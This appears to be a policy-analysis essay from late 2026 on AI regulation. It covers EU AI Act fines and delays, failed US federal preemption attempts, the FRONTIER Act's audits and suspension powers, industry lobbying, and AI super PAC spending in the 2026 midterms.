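The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much broader than any American AI law. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, hundreds of times New York's maximum.

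Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in the same month, but a law known as the Omnibus delayed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The EU let another part of its rules take effect on schedule.

More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked in 2025 for a two-year pause. The Commission attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed. Lobbying and late standards may both have contributed. Companies can hardly show that they meet unfinished standards, so some delay was sensible. But industry experts sit on the committees that write those standards, and postponing legal duties whenever the standards are late gives them little reason to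 hurry.

### Three failed attempts to override the states

Federal rules weakened first. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, arguing that existing AI policies held back innovation. This was erosion because he did not claim that new evidence had shown the models to be safer.

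The industry did much worse when it asked Congress for preemption. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws attached it to a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither the capture nor the shock explanation fits the Senate vote well, because rich companies wanted the moratorium and lost, and no AI disaster was in the news. Many Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, so the states' wish to keep their own powers probably mattered more than any new evidence about AI.

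In 2026, officials in Washington became more worried about AI itself. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, but in early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

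This episode supports both the shock view and the optimists' view. The announcement was sudden and alarming, as the shock view requires, but people were alarmed by a company's report of what its model could do. Officials responded to evidence of the capability before that capability had led to a major attack, but their first response was a review that companies could decline.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use the models. In return, it would have required large developers to undergo an outside audit every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)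 reports that the auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups backed the draft, while unions and consumer groups objected to its preemption clause. Groups focused on AI safety also criticized the draft. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, who leads one such group, objects that it would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing.

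The case for a national standard deserves more credit than its opponents give it. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA president Matt Schruers argues that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on small businesses, which might withdraw from some states. His group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes. Officials without their own economists would find that number hard to check.

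### From a ceiling to a floor

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes yearly audits for large developers and continuous assessment of the very largest by licensed outside organisations. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The summary also lists loss of control as a reportable incident without mentioning injury, so the bill would cover more near misses than New York's law.

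The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer appealed, the Secretary would have to justify the order, and even a final order would expire after 90 days unless he made a fresh finding of danger. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof when it tried to stop a model, whereas Barkett and colleagues would place that burden on the company before release. The bill would still give the government more power than the voluntary reviews, under which no federal official could stop a model.

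The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a revised outline that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one, an approach called "floor preemption". The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

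A floor would be hard to apply. The June federal draft gave companies 15 days to report most incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours, but only the federal draft required audits. A judge comparing the two laws as a whole might not be able to tell which was more protective. Comparing them provision by provision would be easier, but companies would then have to follow the strictest rule any state has on each point, which is the patchwork they want to avoid.

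The terms of preemption have grown steadily worse for the industry, which is the opposite of what one would expect if its influence simply accumulated with time. In 2025, its allies asked for ten years without state AI laws and offered no federal safety rules in exchange. By June 2026, the proposal was three years of preemption in exchange for audits, and by November, Trahan's proposal would not have overridden stricter state laws at all.

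The reason the terms changed is less clear. The attack on Hugging Face came between the June draft and the November outline, but so did the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trahan published her outline 16 days after the vote. She may have learned from the incidents or realised that she no longer needed Republican votes in the House. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

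Other bills are more clearly a response to the summer's attacks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, to set security standards for agents and to require a way to shut AI systems down. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. These efforts fit Kingdon's idea of a policy window, since many people are trying to attach a proposal to the same problem.

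None of these bills has become law. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, but most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto what passes. At a panel discussion on 1 December, Butler did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year, Fiefia was not confident of one, and Schruers doubted that any law would be comprehensive.

The White House preferred an agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Companies that had fought audit requirements in state laws accepted audits in principle, which suggests that the summer's incidents had made audits harder to refuse in public. But a company can still dismiss its auditor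 without breaking a law, so the auditor is weak protection in a year without such incidents.

### What the lobbying figures measure

The industry has increased its lobbying. OpenSecrets, which compiles US lobbying disclosures, counted 458 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's yearly spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million between those years, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. In Brussels, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the EU's transparency register to estimate that the digital industry's yearly lobbying spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025.

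These numbers measure different things, so they cannot show where the industry is more powerful. The European totals cover every digital subject, including advertising and competition law. The American count includes any organisation that mentions AI in its disclosures, which could be a hospital group or a union as well as OpenAI. Some of the spending also supports regulation.

The AI industry's growing lobbying effort has had mixed results. It lost the vote on the moratorium and the argument in Connecticut, but it got a weaker law in New York and a delay in Europe. It seems to have done better when it asked for a postponement or a smaller fine than when it asked legislators to give up their own power. That would fit Carpenter and Moss's view that capture comes in degrees, although these are only a few well-known cases and could easily mislead.

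### The 2026 midterms

The largest sums went into elections. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on campaigns, tried to influence AI policy through the 2026 midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

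Public First wants stricter rules, and much of its support comes from Anthropic and people connected to the company. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Stigler would suspect a company of seeking rules that hurt its rivals. This is possible, since Anthropic already publishes much of what the new laws require. But the main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would do little to keep out start-ups.

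Estimates of AI groups' election spending differ because they cover different periods and contests. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* repeats figures that CNBC took from federal filings, while NDTV Profit gives totals reported after the election.

| Source | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge, 29 October | Both networks in the primaries, from federal records | $50.7 million |
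| UA.News | Both sides' spending on federal candidates, from filings to 20 October | $78.5 million |
| Stan, 5 November | AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, from the tracker Tech Influence Watch | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit, after the election | Public First's own figure of over $63 million, plus at least $54 million by Leading the Future | Over $117 million |

The amounts UA.News lists for the two sides add up to $73 million, which leaves $5.5 million of the total unexplained. The last figure is probably higher because it includes contests outside Congress. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

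The most expensive fight was over Bores, who wrote New York's law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent between $8 million and $8.3 million against him, depending on the count, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%.

The side with more money had lost, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters had not chosen an opponent of regulation. A legislator elsewhere could still take the result as a warning not to write AI laws, but the victory also reduced support for Leading the Future. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The network then spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

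Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, or 85%, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 won, or 59%. These rates are almost no evidence of which group had more influence. If 36 of the 48 candidates had a 97% chance of winning and the other 12 had an even chance, about 41 would win on average even if the group's money made no difference. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

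The contested races went badly for Leading the Future. It spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that usually elects Republicans. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI act, won seats in the House with Public First's help. The candidates Leading the Future helped elect may also disappoint it. Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, publicly backed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

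These results count against the idea that a rich industry can buy the policy it wants, at least while voters are paying attention. Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do more harm than good. But an industry that wants no federal law needs only 41 senators to block a bill, and money spent on safe seats may buy enough goodwill to keep a few of them undecided. Leading the Future also ended the campaign with just over $20 million, which it can spend once the public is paying less attention.

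### Laws in force

As of December 2026, few of the AI rules that politicians have debated since 2023 carry enforceable penalties. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the European Commission has had the power to fine model providers for four months, and New York cannot enforce its law until January 2027. The regulators have barely started work, so it is too early to look for the pattern Bernstein described, in which regulators come to serve the industries they oversee as they age.

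The state laws also depend heavily on what companies choose to report. Without audits, New York officials will learn that a developer broke its own framework mainly if the developer reveals it or an employee speaks out, and the final act does not protect that employee. The law forbids materially false statements about compliance, but officials need a reason to suspect a statement before they can investigate it. The new office will also have to hire and keep people who can read a risk assessment critically.

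More than two dozen members of the U.S. House have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Lau and colleagues report that it will draw on its members' contacts in industry and government to work out what happened. This could help Congress learn from near misses, but unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, a caucus cannot compel a company to hand over its records.

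New York's office must publish its first report on AI incidents by January 2028, about two years after Hochul signed the law. It will contain only anonymised, combined information.
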